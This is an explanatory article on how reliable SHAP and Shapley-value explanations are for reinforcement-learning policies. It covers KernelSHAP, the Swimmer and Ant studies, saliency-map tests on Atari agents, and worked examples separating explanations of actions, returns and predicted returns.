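# The reliability of SHAP values for reinforcement-learning policies

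## Policies, Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP values divide the output of a machine-learning model among its inputs. If a model puts a loan applicant's risk of default at 30 per cent, against an average of 20 per cent, the SHAP values of income, age and the other inputs add up to the difference of ten percentage points. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the method, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Researchers usually applied it to classifiers and other supervised models, which learn from examples with known answers. They now also apply it to reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, covers more than 250 papers on explaining such agents and lists SHAP among the methods first used on classifiers and later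 adopted by the field.

### An agent and its task

*Swimmer*, a task from the standard reinforcement-learning library Gymnasium, is small enough to describe in full. A simulated robot in a two-dimensional pool has three rigid links, connected in a chain by two motorised joints called rotors. The goal is to move right as fast as possible by pushing against the fluid.

The agent is the decision-maker that controls the robot. The robot's body and the fluid are part of the environment. At each step the agent receives eight numbers, called features, that describe the current state: the angle of the front tip, the angles of the two rotors, the velocity of the tip along each axis of the pool, and the angular velocities of the tip and the two rotors. It then outputs an action, here a pair of torques between −1 and 1, one for each rotor. The environment advances by 0.04 seconds and returns a reward,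 which is the robot's velocity to the right over that interval minus a very small penalty for large torques.

Saulières reserves "observation" for the partial information an agent receives when it cannot see the whole state. The eight numbers are strictly an observation, because by default they leave out the robot's position in the pool. The distinction matters little for Swimmer, because the reward depends only on the change in position.

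The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, often with a discount on later ones:

$$G_t=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R$ is the reward at each step and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A Swimmer episode lasts 1,000 steps. In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024) trained a Swimmer agent whose undiscounted return averaged 353.5 over 100 episodes. Since the reward is essentially the distance moved in a step divided by 0.04 seconds, this return corresponds to swimming about 14 metres in 40 seconds of simulated time.

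A policy $\pi$ is the function the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, and a stochastic policy gives a probability for each available action. A value function gives the expected return: $v^\pi(s)$ from state $s$ if the agent follows $\pi$, and $q^\pi(s,a)$ if it first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. For the agent just described, the undiscounted value at the start of an episode averages about 353.5. In most current systems, a neural network represents the policy, and another often estimates the value function.

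Training involves many random choices, such as the network's initial weights and the agent's exploratory actions. A number called the training seed fixes these choices. Running the same code with another seed produces another agent, whose policy may differ even if its return is similar. Engelhardt and colleagues report a spread of ±2.41 around the 353.5. This is the variation between a single trained agent's episodes, which each start from a slightly different position, so it does not measure how much the results would change with another seed.

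### The Shapley value

SHAP is based on a rule from cooperative game theory, proposed by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the rule with a parliament of 100 members. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, and party C has 2. Members vote with their party, and a motion needs 51 votes to pass.

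The three parties are the players. A characteristic function $v$ gives each group of them a payoff of 1 if the group can pass a motion and 0 if it cannot. The payoff is 0 for the empty group and for each party alone. It is 1 for any two parties (A and B have 98 votes, A and C have 51, and B and C have 51) and for all three.

The three parties can join a coalition one at a time in six possible orders. A party's contribution in each order is the amount by which $v$ rises when it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of its contributions over all six orders. No party wins alone and any two win together, so $v$ always rises from 0 to 1 when the second party joins. A is second in BAC and CAB, B in ABC and CBA, and C in ACB and BCA. Each party is therefore second in two of the six orders, so every party has a Shapley value of 1/3, including the one with two seats.

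In general, for a set of players $F$ and a player $i$,

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is what $i$ adds to a group $S$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. For party A the sum has four terms:

| Parties already in $S$ | Weight | $v(S)$ | $v(S)$ once A joins | Term |
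|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 1/6 |
| C | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 1/6 |
| B and C | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The terms add up to 1/3, as before. The argument for preferring this rule to others is that it alone satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to $v(F)-v(\emptyset)$, the payoff of the full group less that of the empty one.
- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of two games, each player's value is the same weighted sum of its values in those games.
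- Symmetry: two players who add equal amounts to every group that contains neither of them receive equal values.
- Nullity: a player who adds nothing to any group receives zero.

Credit in proportion to seats (0.49, 0.49 and 0.02) would satisfy efficiency but break symmetry, because C adds as much as A to every group that contains neither. If the seats change to 51, 47 and 2, the largest party wins alone and the other two never make a difference, so the Shapley values are 1, 0 and 0. An equal split would still give each party 1/3, which violates nullity but satisfies the other three axioms.

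This last case shows that nullity has to be a separate axiom when efficiency takes the weaker form above. Beechey and colleagues incorrectly call it a consequence of efficiency, linearity and symmetry. Their remark does hold for Shapley's original version of efficiency, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry reproduces. In that version, any group that by itself determines the payoff must divide all of it among its members, which leaves nothing for players outside the group.

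### From a policy to a game

SHAP explains a model's output by treating the features as the players and the output as the payoff. For the Swimmer policy at a given moment, the players are the eight feature values and the payoff is the torque on one rotor. The torque on the other rotor is the payoff of a separate game, so a single moment yields sixteen SHAP values. The payoff of the empty group is called the base value, and in practice it is the policy's average output over some collection of states. By efficiency, if the average torque on a rotor is 0.1 and the present torque is 0.7, the eight values for that rotor add up to 0.6, so they explain only the difference from the average and not the average itself.

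The groups in between are the difficult ones. A parliament can vote without party B, but a trained policy needs all eight numbers, and *ReShap* (2026) points out that it is generally undefined when some are missing. Someone has to supply a characteristic function, a rule for the output when the policy has only part of its input.

Beechey and colleagues show how much depends on this rule. An autonomous vehicle comes to a junction where a road sign gives the direction of and the distance to its destination, and it turns right. They consider two agents that both turn right with certainty when the whole sign is visible. Agent A follows the direction and, without it, picks left or right at random. Agent B turns right if it can read either the direction or the distance, and picks at random only if it can read neither. With two features there are two orders, so the contribution of the direction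 is an average of two differences in the probability of turning right:

- Agent A: ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5, which leaves 0 for the distance.
- Agent B: ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25, with another 0.25 for the distance.

Both agents show the same behaviour at the junction. Their explanations differ only because the agents would act differently if part of the sign were covered, and for most trained policies nobody has observed how they act in that case.

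Lundberg and Lee define the output for a partial input as the expected output given the known features. In practice, the software fills in the missing features with values from background data, a stored set of observations. It can draw these values independently of the known features (marginal replacement) or draw values consistent with them (conditional replacement).

### KernelSHAP step by step

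Even with such a rule, the number of feature sets is a problem. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the computation needed for an exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of features. Swimmer has $2^8=256$ sets, while Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with 27 features, has about 134 million. KernelSHAP, the estimator that Lundberg and Lee proposed for models of any kind, needs only the ability to run the model on chosen inputs. For one state $x$ and one output, it works as follows.

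1. Sample sets of features. Write each set as a string $z$ of zeros and ones, with 1 for a known feature and 0 for a hidden one.
2. Build complete inputs. Known features keep their values from $x$, and hidden ones take values from the background data. If the background is a single row of zeros, a hidden feature simply becomes zero, which for Swimmer describes a straight robot at rest.
3. Run the policy on these inputs and average the outputs for each set over the background rows. The average is $v(z)$.
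4. Fit a linear model $g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_j\phi_j z_j$ to these averages by weighted least squares.
5. Read off the coefficients. $\phi_0$ is the base value, and $\phi_j$ is the SHAP value of feature $j$.

The weights in step 4 are what connects the regression to game theory. For $M$ features, a set with $|z|$ known features receives the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}$$

With Swimmer's eight features, this weight is 1/8 for sets with one or seven known features and 1/160 for sets with four. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full set, so the fit must match the output exactly for those two sets, which guarantees efficiency. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, the regression over all feature sets gives the exact Shapley values.

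We can check the Shapley values for Agent B at the junction by hand. The base value is 0.5, the two coefficients must add up to 0.5, and each feature alone raises the output to 1. Both single-feature sets have the same weight, so the best fit minimises $(0.5-\phi_1)^2+(0.5-\phi_2)^2$ and gives 0.25 for each feature. The fitted model predicts an output of 0.75 for either feature alone, but the true output is 1. Its coefficients are still the exact Shapley values, so a poor linear fit does not indicate a poor estimate.

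The proof takes $v$ as given. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that KernelSHAP uses marginal replacement by default and so assumes that features are independent, which the joint angles and velocities of a swimming robot are not. Engelhardt and colleagues note that the computed values depend on the background data and on chance as well as on the model.

Software defaults also affect SHAP values. The SHAP documentation gives a default budget of 2,048 evaluations plus two per feature. For Swimmer, that is 2,064 evaluations, more than enough to cover all 256 feature sets, so only the choice of background data remains open. For Ant, the budget of 2,102 covers a tiny fraction of the sets. Since version 0.47.0, the fit also keeps only the ten strongest features by default, which for Ant would leave at least 17 of the 27 features at zero in any one explanation. Users of recent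 releases, such as version 0.52.0 of 28 May 2026 (SHAP, *Release notes*, 2026), should check this setting before concluding that a feature with a value of zero has no influence.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

People who call a policy's SHAP values reliable may be answering any of four questions, and a good answer to one does not answer the others.

The policy, the state and the rule for replacing hidden features together determine the exact Shapley values, so any estimate of them has a definite error. For large policies, the exact values are usually infeasible to compute, so researchers compare the estimate with one that uses more computation. Engelhardt and colleagues treated values from 1,000 background samples as approximately true and measured how far the values from smaller samples differed from them. Both sets of values use the same replacement rule, so the comparison doesn't test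 whether that rule is sensible.

To test whether an explanation repeats on the same agent, the analyst keeps the policy fixed and either draws new background data or changes the random seed of the SHAP software, which is separate from the training seed. Engelhardt and colleagues ran each of their background-data settings five times and found little variation in the error. However, runs can agree even when the explanation is poor. For example, with a single row of zeros as background, KernelSHAP would return the same sixteen numbers for a Swimmer state every time, whether or not zeros are a reasonable stand-in for missing information.

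Engelhardt and colleagues computed SHAP values for one trained agent per task and did not compare training seeds, so their results don't show whether the values would be similar for a retrained agent. A difference between seeds would not by itself indicate a fault in SHAP. If one training run produced agent A from the junction example and another produced agent B, exact explanations of the two should differ. It would then be a mistake to present either explanation as a fact about the task.

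An accurate SHAP value may not support the claim drawn from it. People usually want to conclude something from the value, such as that a robot relies on a certain sensor or could do without it. In the junction example from Beechey and colleagues, the left and right routes are equally long, so the sign influences which way the agent turns but not how far it travels. A perfectly accurate SHAP value for the turn would therefore be poor evidence that the sign matters to the outcome.

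Engelhardt and colleagues tested a claim of this type. They measured each feature's importance as its average absolute SHAP value over many states, then replaced the feature with its average value throughout new episodes and recorded the return. In Swimmer, the return generally fell most when they replaced features of high importance. In Hopper, a one-legged robot that can fall over, replacing almost any feature ruined the agent's performance, even if the feature's importance was low.

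## Why an agent's explanation is harder to check than a classifier's

A lender who uses a classifier to predict defaults can wait to see which borrowers default, then use those outcomes as labels to measure how often the predictions were right. The lender can't check the SHAP values this way, because nobody observes whether income really accounted for six of the ten percentage points in a prediction. Explanations of agents also lack this kind of ground truth.

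An explanation can be wrong without anyone noticing. Saliency maps, for example, are heatmaps of the image regions that supposedly matter most to a model's output. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) cites a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that, in image classification, some types of map depended only weakly on the parameters the network had learned. Such maps reveal little about what the network learned, even if they look plausible.

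Labels still help indirectly, because an analyst can hide a feature in every row of a test set and count how many more predictions are wrong. Each row counts once, and hiding one applicant's income doesn't affect the next applicant. Reinforcement learning lacks most of what makes this check easy.

### What a sequence of decisions changes

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that nobody tells the agent which actions to take, so an analyst has no list of correct actions to check its choices against. The analyst can still hide a feature and count how often the action changes, but a different action isn't necessarily worse. In the junction example from Beechey and colleagues, two turns are equally good.

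The states are also not independent samples. Two successive states of Swimmer are nearly identical, so a feature importance averaged over 1,000 of them is less certain than the number suggests. Suppose that a feature's absolute SHAP value follows a simple autoregressive process, with correlation $\rho$ between one step and the next. The average of $n$ values is then about as precise as the average of

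$$n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. With an assumed $\rho$ of 0.98, 1,000 steps are worth about ten independent states. Taking states from many separate episodes reduces the problem.

An agent's explanation is also harder to check because the agent's own actions determine which states it meets. In imitation learning, a learner copies an expert's actions. If the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the expert visits, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps when it acts alone, because a single mistake may lead to states that the expert never visited (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*). With $\epsilon$ = 0.0001 and $T$ = 1,000, we would expect 0.1 mistakes if errors did not compound, but as many as 100 if they do.

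A policy with a hidden feature is in a similar position to this learner. Feature importance is usually calculated from states that the intact policy visited, but the policy may reach different states without the feature. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can be worse with continuous actions, such as Swimmer's torques. Even in some stable and seemingly benign control problems, a simple copying policy's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Both results concern worst cases in imitation learning rather than SHAP values, but they show that a small average change in actions does not always mean a small change in return.

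The return measures success, but it is a poor substitute for labels because the reward for an action may arrive many steps later, mixed with the rewards for everything the agent did in between. The cause of a decision may also lie at a much earlier step, as Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) point out in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. The SHAP values of a single action cannot identify such a cause, because they attribute the action only to the features of the current observation.

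Returns also vary between episodes. Engelhardt and colleagues report an average return of 5,967 for their Ant agent, with a spread of ±810 over 100 episodes. Relative to the average return, that spread is about 20 times Swimmer's. If hiding a feature lowered the average return by 1 per cent and left the spread unchanged, an analyst would need about 1,500 Ant episodes with the feature and 1,500 without it for the drop to be twice its standard error. For Swimmer, four of each would be enough.

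Such a test usually requires running new episodes rather than reusing a stored set of states, because hiding a feature can change one action, and every later state may then change too. Dividing the return itself among the features takes much more computation. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* counts a separate optimisation problem for every combination of a state and a set of known features. With Swimmer's 256 feature sets, explaining 1,000 states would mean solving 256,000 problems, unless one model can learn to solve many of them together.

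### An invented example: the toppling robot

The change in an agent's actions can differ greatly from the change in its return. For example, a hypothetical robot earns a reward of 1 for each step that it begins upright. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and ends early if the robot falls. With all its features visible, the robot never falls, so its return is always 1,000.

Hiding feature A changes the action in 1 per cent of steps, and each changed action has a 50 per cent chance of toppling the robot. The risk of falling is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 per step, so the chance of staying up for the whole episode is

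$$0.995^{1000}\approx 0.0067,$$

or about 0.7 per cent. The average return drops from 1,000 to about 199.

Hiding feature B changes the action in 30 per cent of steps, but the return stays at 1,000 because all of these changes are harmless. The robot might, for example, swing an arm differently.

If each changed action differs from the original by the same amount, the average change in action is 30 times as large for B as for A. SHAP feature importance is also an average over steps, so it would tend to rank B far above A, even though the robot can't stay up without A.

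When a feature is hidden from a classifier, its accuracy cannot fall by more than the share of its predictions that change. If 1 per cent of predictions change on 10,000 test cases, and all 100 were right before and are wrong now, accuracy falls by only one percentage point.

Another result from Ross and colleagues shows what makes the difference. Translated to this setting, the loss from altering a policy is at most

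$$u\,T\,\epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is how often the altered policy departs from the original in the states that the altered policy visits, and $u$ is the most reward that a single departure can lose if the original policy takes over afterwards. If the robot could always regain its balance, so that a changed action never lost more than three steps' reward, hiding A would reduce the total reward by at most 3 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 30. But a changed action at the start of an episode has an even chance of losing nearly all the reward, so $u$ is about 500 and the bound is 5,000, which is more than the robot can lose. The bound therefore guarantees nothing. Actions change equally often in both cases, so the bounds differ only because of the robot's ability to recover.

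The example assumes that the risk is the same at every step, but real tasks often have a few decisive moments. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2020) calls a state critical if the choice of action there dramatically changes the prospects of success or failure. It identifies these states by how strongly the estimated return $q(s,a)$ varies across the available actions.

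*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a second network that decides at each step whether to replace the agent's action with a random one. This network receives the agent's reward plus a bonus for every replacement, so it learns to keep the agent's action only where it matters.

Both methods identify states rather than features, so neither alone would reveal that the robot depends on A. But they do give a reason to distrust importance averaged over all states. A feature that matters only in a few critical states can have low average importance, and the agent may still fail without it, much as Hopper failed without features of low importance.

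### What happened with saliency maps

Agents in simulators have one advantage, which is that an analyst can rerun an episode with something changed and see what the agent does. A lender cannot rerun a loan with a different income. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) used such reruns in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* to test saliency maps of agents that play Atari games from screen images. Some types of saliency map work in a similar way to SHAP values, by blurring or masking part of the image and recording how the network's output changes.

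Researchers had drawn confident conclusions from saliency maps. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. All 46 treated a salient region as the focus of the agent's attention, and 40 went on to explain the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. For one of these, researchers who suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent was memorising its route placed an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent ignored it. Other claims were hard to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

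Atrey and colleagues ran their own tests in Toybox, a set of Atari games whose internal state researchers can edit. They could move an object or change the score, and the game would draw a normal screen. Blurring or masking pixels, however, can produce images that the game would never show, and the network's output on those images may not be meaningful.

In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Saliency maps often highlight a tunnel through the bricks, which led to a popular claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole brick pattern sideways. An agent that recognises tunnels should respond to the tunnel in its new place, but the tunnel's saliency weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original saliency pattern. This is good evidence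 that the agent doesn't recognise tunnels wherever they appear, but it doesn't prove that the original map was wrong, since the agent may have learned to respond to a tunnel in one particular place.

In *Amidar*, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the saliency maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player. This suggested that the agent used the score to track its position along a familiar route. Atrey and colleagues tested four changes to the displayed number, in which they fixed it, counted it down from 3,000, repeatedly reset it to zero, or repeatedly replaced it with a random number. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, usually because it died early, so the display influenced its play. Yet the score's saliency over time stayed close to its original pattern. Across three types of map, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency never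 exceeded 0.29, which means that one accounted for at most about 8 per cent of the variation in the other. Someone who saw only the maps could not have told which changes would reduce the reward most.

Enemies in *Amidar* also seemed more salient when they were close to the player, suggesting that the agent was watching for collisions. In 1,000 recorded frames, maps made by blurring the image weakly supported this idea. The correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency was between −0.19 and −0.32 for all five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies themselves, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. The other two types of map offered even less support. Atrey and colleagues report no correlation for the blurring maps, which is too strong for the recorded frames but reasonable for the interventions.

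*Exploratory Not Explanatory* concludes that saliency maps are useful for exploration but do not by themselves explain an agent's behaviour. The evidence comes from two games and one training algorithm, and it doesn't include SHAP. Part of the criticism is that people have to guess what a highlighted patch of pixels represents, which applies less to an agent like Swimmer, whose features are named quantities such as joint angles. The *Amidar* score result is more worrying for SHAP users, because attributions barely changed while rewards differed greatly, and this problem isn't specific to images.

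Later researchers evaluated these maps more systematically. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* reports what it calls the first computational comparison of how faithfully different maps reflect the decisions of deep reinforcement-learning agents. It applies the 2018 checks for dependence on learned parameters to agents. It also uses an insertion metric, which measures whether the pixels a map ranks highest influence the agent's decision. A map that passes both tests is better evidence about the agent's choice of action, but, as the toppling robot shows, it is not enough to support a claim about the return.

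*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the use of saliency maps on agents as mainly exploratory and notes a lack of systematic, quantitative analysis. One exception it reviews is a 2021 comparison with human players, in which the agents' maps grew more similar to human gaze patterns as their performance improved during training. This is some evidence that the maps are accurate, but it is weak because an agent can play well by using cues that people ignore.

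## Choosing whether to explain the action, the return or the predicted return

The toppling robot depended on a feature that rarely changed its actions, so explanations of its actions and of its return would rank its features differently. Before computing any SHAP values, an analyst has to choose whether to explain the actions, the return, or the return that a value function predicts. The SHAP software accepts any function of the features, so it gives no warning when the function doesn't match the analyst's question.

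In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) proposed a framework that separates explanations of the action, the return and the predicted return. They named it Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL) and extended it in 2025.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

In the 2025 version, Beechey and colleagues name three targets: behaviour (what the agent does), outcomes (what it achieves) and predictions (what someone expects it to achieve). Each target has its own characteristic function. Let $C$ be the set of known features in state $s$, and $s_C$ their values. The framework mainly uses conditional replacement, which weights each state $s'$ that matches the known values by how often the agent visits it, written $p^\pi(s'\mid s_C)$.

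For behaviour, the payoff is the average probability of an action $a$ over the matching states:

$$\pi_C(s,a)=\sum_{s'}p^\pi(s'\mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a)$$

Beechey and colleagues prove that this policy is the closest to the original, in mean squared error, of all policies that use only the features in $C$. It represents an agent that imitates its usual behaviour as well as it can from those features alone.

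For predictions, the payoff is an average of the estimated returns $\hat v^\pi$ over the same states:

$$\hat v_C(s)=\sum_{s'}p^\pi(s'\mid s_C)\,\hat v^\pi(s')$$

Explaining an outcome requires the agent to act on the reduced information. It follows $\pi_C$ whenever it is in state $s$ and its original policy $\pi$ everywhere else, and the payoff is the expected return from $s$. Predictions and outcomes are easy to confuse because both are measured in units of return, but hiding a feature from a prediction changes only the forecast, while hiding it from the agent may change what the agent does.

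In 2023, Beechey and colleagues used "performance" for what the 2025 paper calls outcomes, and named their method SVERL-P. They presented Shapley values of a value function mainly as a mistake, saying these have "no relation to the performance or behaviour of an agent". The 2025 paper keeps the warning but accepts predictions as something to explain in their own right.

### Gridworld-A and Tic-Tac-Toe

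Gridworld-A, from the 2023 paper, has two columns and three rows, so it is small enough to work through by hand. The agent starts in one of the two bottom squares, with equal probability, and the episode ends when it reaches the top row. Each move subtracts 1 point, and reaching the top row adds 10. The features are the coordinates $x$ and $y$.

The best action is always North, so the return is 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the middle row. An agent that always goes North spends equal time in the four squares below the top row. For state 1, the bottom-left square, the two characteristic functions are:

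| Known features | Squares that match | Predicted return | Return the agent collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | all four | 8.5 | 8 |
| $x$ | the two on the left | 8.5 | 8 |
| $y$ | the two at the bottom | 8 | 8 |
| $x$ and $y$ | bottom left | 8 | 8 |

Learning $y$ lowers the prediction by half a point, whether $x$ is already known or not:

$$\phi_y=\tfrac12\big[(8-8.5)+(8-8.5)\big]=-0.5$$

The prediction value of $x$ is 0. Both features have a value of 0 for the return that the agent collects, because the agent goes North whichever features it observes.

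The −0.5 correctly describes the predicted return, since the bottom row is further from the goal than the average square. It does not show that observing $y$ lowers the agent's return by half a point, or that the agent needs $y$ at all.

The opposite error can occur in Tic-Tac-Toe. The agent and its opponent both play perfectly, so every game ends in a draw. A draw is worth 0 and a loss −1, so the predicted return is 0 in every position, and all nine squares have a prediction value of 0. Beechey and colleagues examine a position in which the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must block the third square. The outcome values are highest for those two marks, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block. A reader who mistook the prediction values for outcome values would conclude that none of the squares affected the agent's return.

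Both examples are extreme, since one has a constant policy and the other a constant value function. Beechey and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks are uncommon. They also compared the two kinds of explanation in every state of a randomly generated grid with 80 open squares, and still found differences.

A feature's outcome value and prediction value can have opposite signs. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the code has two letters, each A or B. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place, which leaves AB and BA. Beechey and colleagues find that this clue has a positive outcome value because it helps the agent choose its next guess. Its prediction value is negative because it implies a lower expected return than a clue of zero, which would have left only BB.

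### Two junctions, three explanations

The autonomous vehicle from the earlier example passes two junctions. At the first, where both routes are equally long, the sign points right and shows 10 miles. At the second, the sign points left and shows 2 miles, and a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map and ends the trip. The vehicle loses 1 point for each action and gains 10 for arriving, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second.

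The vehicle encounters only these two signs, so under conditional replacement either the direction or the distance is enough to identify the junction. The vehicle therefore behaves like Agent B, which turns at random only when it can read neither.

At the second junction, a random turn leads to a return of 9 half the time and −1 the other half, an average of 4. The sign is therefore worth 5 points there, which the two features share equally. At the first junction, a random turn costs nothing. The full set of values is:

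| Target | First junction: direction, distance | Second junction: direction, distance |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Outcome (return collected) | 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Prediction (return expected) | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The behaviour values are identical at the two junctions, although only the second sign affects the return. The prediction values are negative at the first junction because the vehicle has further to go. All three rows are exact Shapley values, but none can be used in place of another.

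### Hiding a feature in one state or in every state

The outcome values described so far are local, because the agent loses information only in the state being explained. Beechey and colleagues also define a global version, in which the agent follows $\pi_C$ in every state. They compute the Shapley values from each starting state and average them over the state distribution.

The local and global versions can give very different results. Suppose the toppling robot loses feature A only in its first state. It then has a 0.5 per cent chance of falling and losing the remaining 999 points, an expected loss of about 5. If it loses the feature for the whole episode, the expected loss is about 801. Someone who wants to know whether a robot could work without a sensor needs the global version. In a task with continuous features, an agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, so a local explanation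 covers a single step.

Gridworld-B shows how both are calculated. The agent should go East from state 1 and then North from states 2, 3 and 4, which gives a return of 6 from state 1. If it moves into a wall, it loses a point and stays where it is. The agent spends one-seventh of its time in state 1, so when both coordinates are hidden, it goes East with probability 1/7 and North with probability 6/7.

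From state 1, that agent needs seven attempts on average to go East, and its return falls to 0. If it knows $y$, the probability of East rises to 1/3 and the return to 4. If it knows $x$, it goes East at once and collects the full 6. The local outcome values are

$$\phi_x=\tfrac12\big[(6-0)+(6-4)\big]=4,\qquad \phi_y=\tfrac12\big[(4-0)+(6-6)\big]=2.$$

In state 2, $y$ has a slightly negative value. An agent that observes only $y$ can't distinguish states 1 and 2, so it goes East too often.

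In the global version, the agent also wastes moves in the later states, so its return from state 1 without any features falls further, to −0.5. The 2023 paper reports global values of 1.43 for $x$ and 0.64 for $y$. A hand calculation for the maze as the 2025 paper describes it gives about 0.86 and 0.36. Both results rank $x$ above $y$, so the ranking is better established than the sizes of the values.

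In the global version, the agent lacks information in every state, so it may reach states that the original agent never visited. If none of the states the original visited matches the known features, the formula gives no action, a problem the local version avoids.

Averaging the local behaviour or prediction values is not a substitute, because Beechey and colleagues prove that, with conditional replacement, each feature's signed values average exactly zero over the state distribution. In Gridworld-A, for example, the prediction value of $y$ is −0.5 in the bottom row and +0.5 in the middle row. Feature importance avoids this cancellation by using absolute values, but this hides whether a feature raises or lowers the output. Local outcome values need not cancel, but Beechey and colleagues leave open whether averaging them is informative.

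### Choosing a number that represents the action

An analyst who explains behaviour must express an action as a number, which for discrete actions should be a probability. Software often codes actions as integers, such as 0 for left, 1 for straight on and 2 for right. If SHAP hides a feature and half of the replacement values lead to left and half to right, the average code is 1, which means straight on. The agent never chose that action, and numbering the actions differently would change the SHAP values. Averaging probabilities gives 50 per cent left and 50 per cent right, which is a meaningful description of a policy.

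Each action then has its own set of SHAP values. The probabilities always add up to 1, so if a feature raises the probability of one action, it must lower that of another. It is worth looking at all the actions rather than only the chosen one. In a grid of four squares from the 2025 paper, the features are a square's number and its colour, and the agent circles clockwise. In square 3, which is green, it goes North. The other green square, number 4, calls for West. The values in square 3 are:

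| Action | Value of the number | Value of the colour |
|---|---|---|
| North (the agent's choice) | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| West | −0.375 | 0.125 |
| East | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| South | −0.125 | −0.125 |

The colour raises the probabilities of the right action and a wrong one by the same amount. Someone who looked only at North would think the colour was mildly helpful.

Explaining the action can give a different result from explaining the return. Beechey and colleagues found an example in one state of the maze Gridworld-C. The feature $x$ contributes more than $y$ to the probability of the best action there, but the two contribute equally to the return because $x$ also makes the worst action more likely.

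Averaging makes sense for continuous actions, such as torques. Many policies draw each action from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the state, and the 2025 framework explains this mean, assuming a fixed variance. If the variance also depends on the state, the SHAP values of the mean don't show which features raise or lower the variance.

Each motor command has its own set of SHAP values, so Ant, with 27 features and eight commands, has 216 values at every step. A feature's influence can differ greatly between commands. Engelhardt and colleagues found that one velocity of Swimmer's front tip had the largest influence on the first of its two rotors but very little on the second.

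To obtain one number per feature, they first calculate the usual feature importance for each command over $N$ states:

$$FI_{j,a}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big|\phi_{j,a}^{(n)}\big|$$

They then divide by the standard deviation of that command, $\sigma(a_i)$, and average over the $A$ commands:

$$FI_j=\frac1A\sum_{i=1}^{A}\frac{FI_{j,a_i}}{\sigma(a_i)}$$

Dividing each importance by the command's standard deviation prevents commands with a wide range from dominating the result. Suppose that a feature has an importance of 0.10 for a command with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.02 for one with a standard deviation of 0.05. The scaled values are 0.2 and 0.4, and the overall importance is their mean, 0.3.

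The formula weights all commands equally by convention. A command that hardly varies gets the same weight as one that drives the robot forward, even if its small variations have no effect on the return. The average can also hide the importance of a feature that controls only one joint, so it makes sense to report the importance for each command alongside the total. Experiments are needed to determine whether the total predicts a loss of return.

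### What published applications explained

Beechey and colleagues review eleven earlier applications of Shapley values to agents. They report that seven explained the action a policy outputs, one explained action probabilities, and three explained a value function. None explained the return the agent actually collects.

Studies of traffic-signal control fall into two of these categories. In 2019, Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla explained the action probabilities of a traffic-light agent. Engelhardt and colleagues say the result shows which inputs are important in certain states and illustrates the decisions made at particular moments. That claim is about behaviour, so it suits an explanation of action probabilities. Two years later, Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan explained a value function for the same kind of task. The two sets of SHAP values explain different quantities, so a disagreement between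 them about, say, the importance of queue length would not mean that either was wrong.

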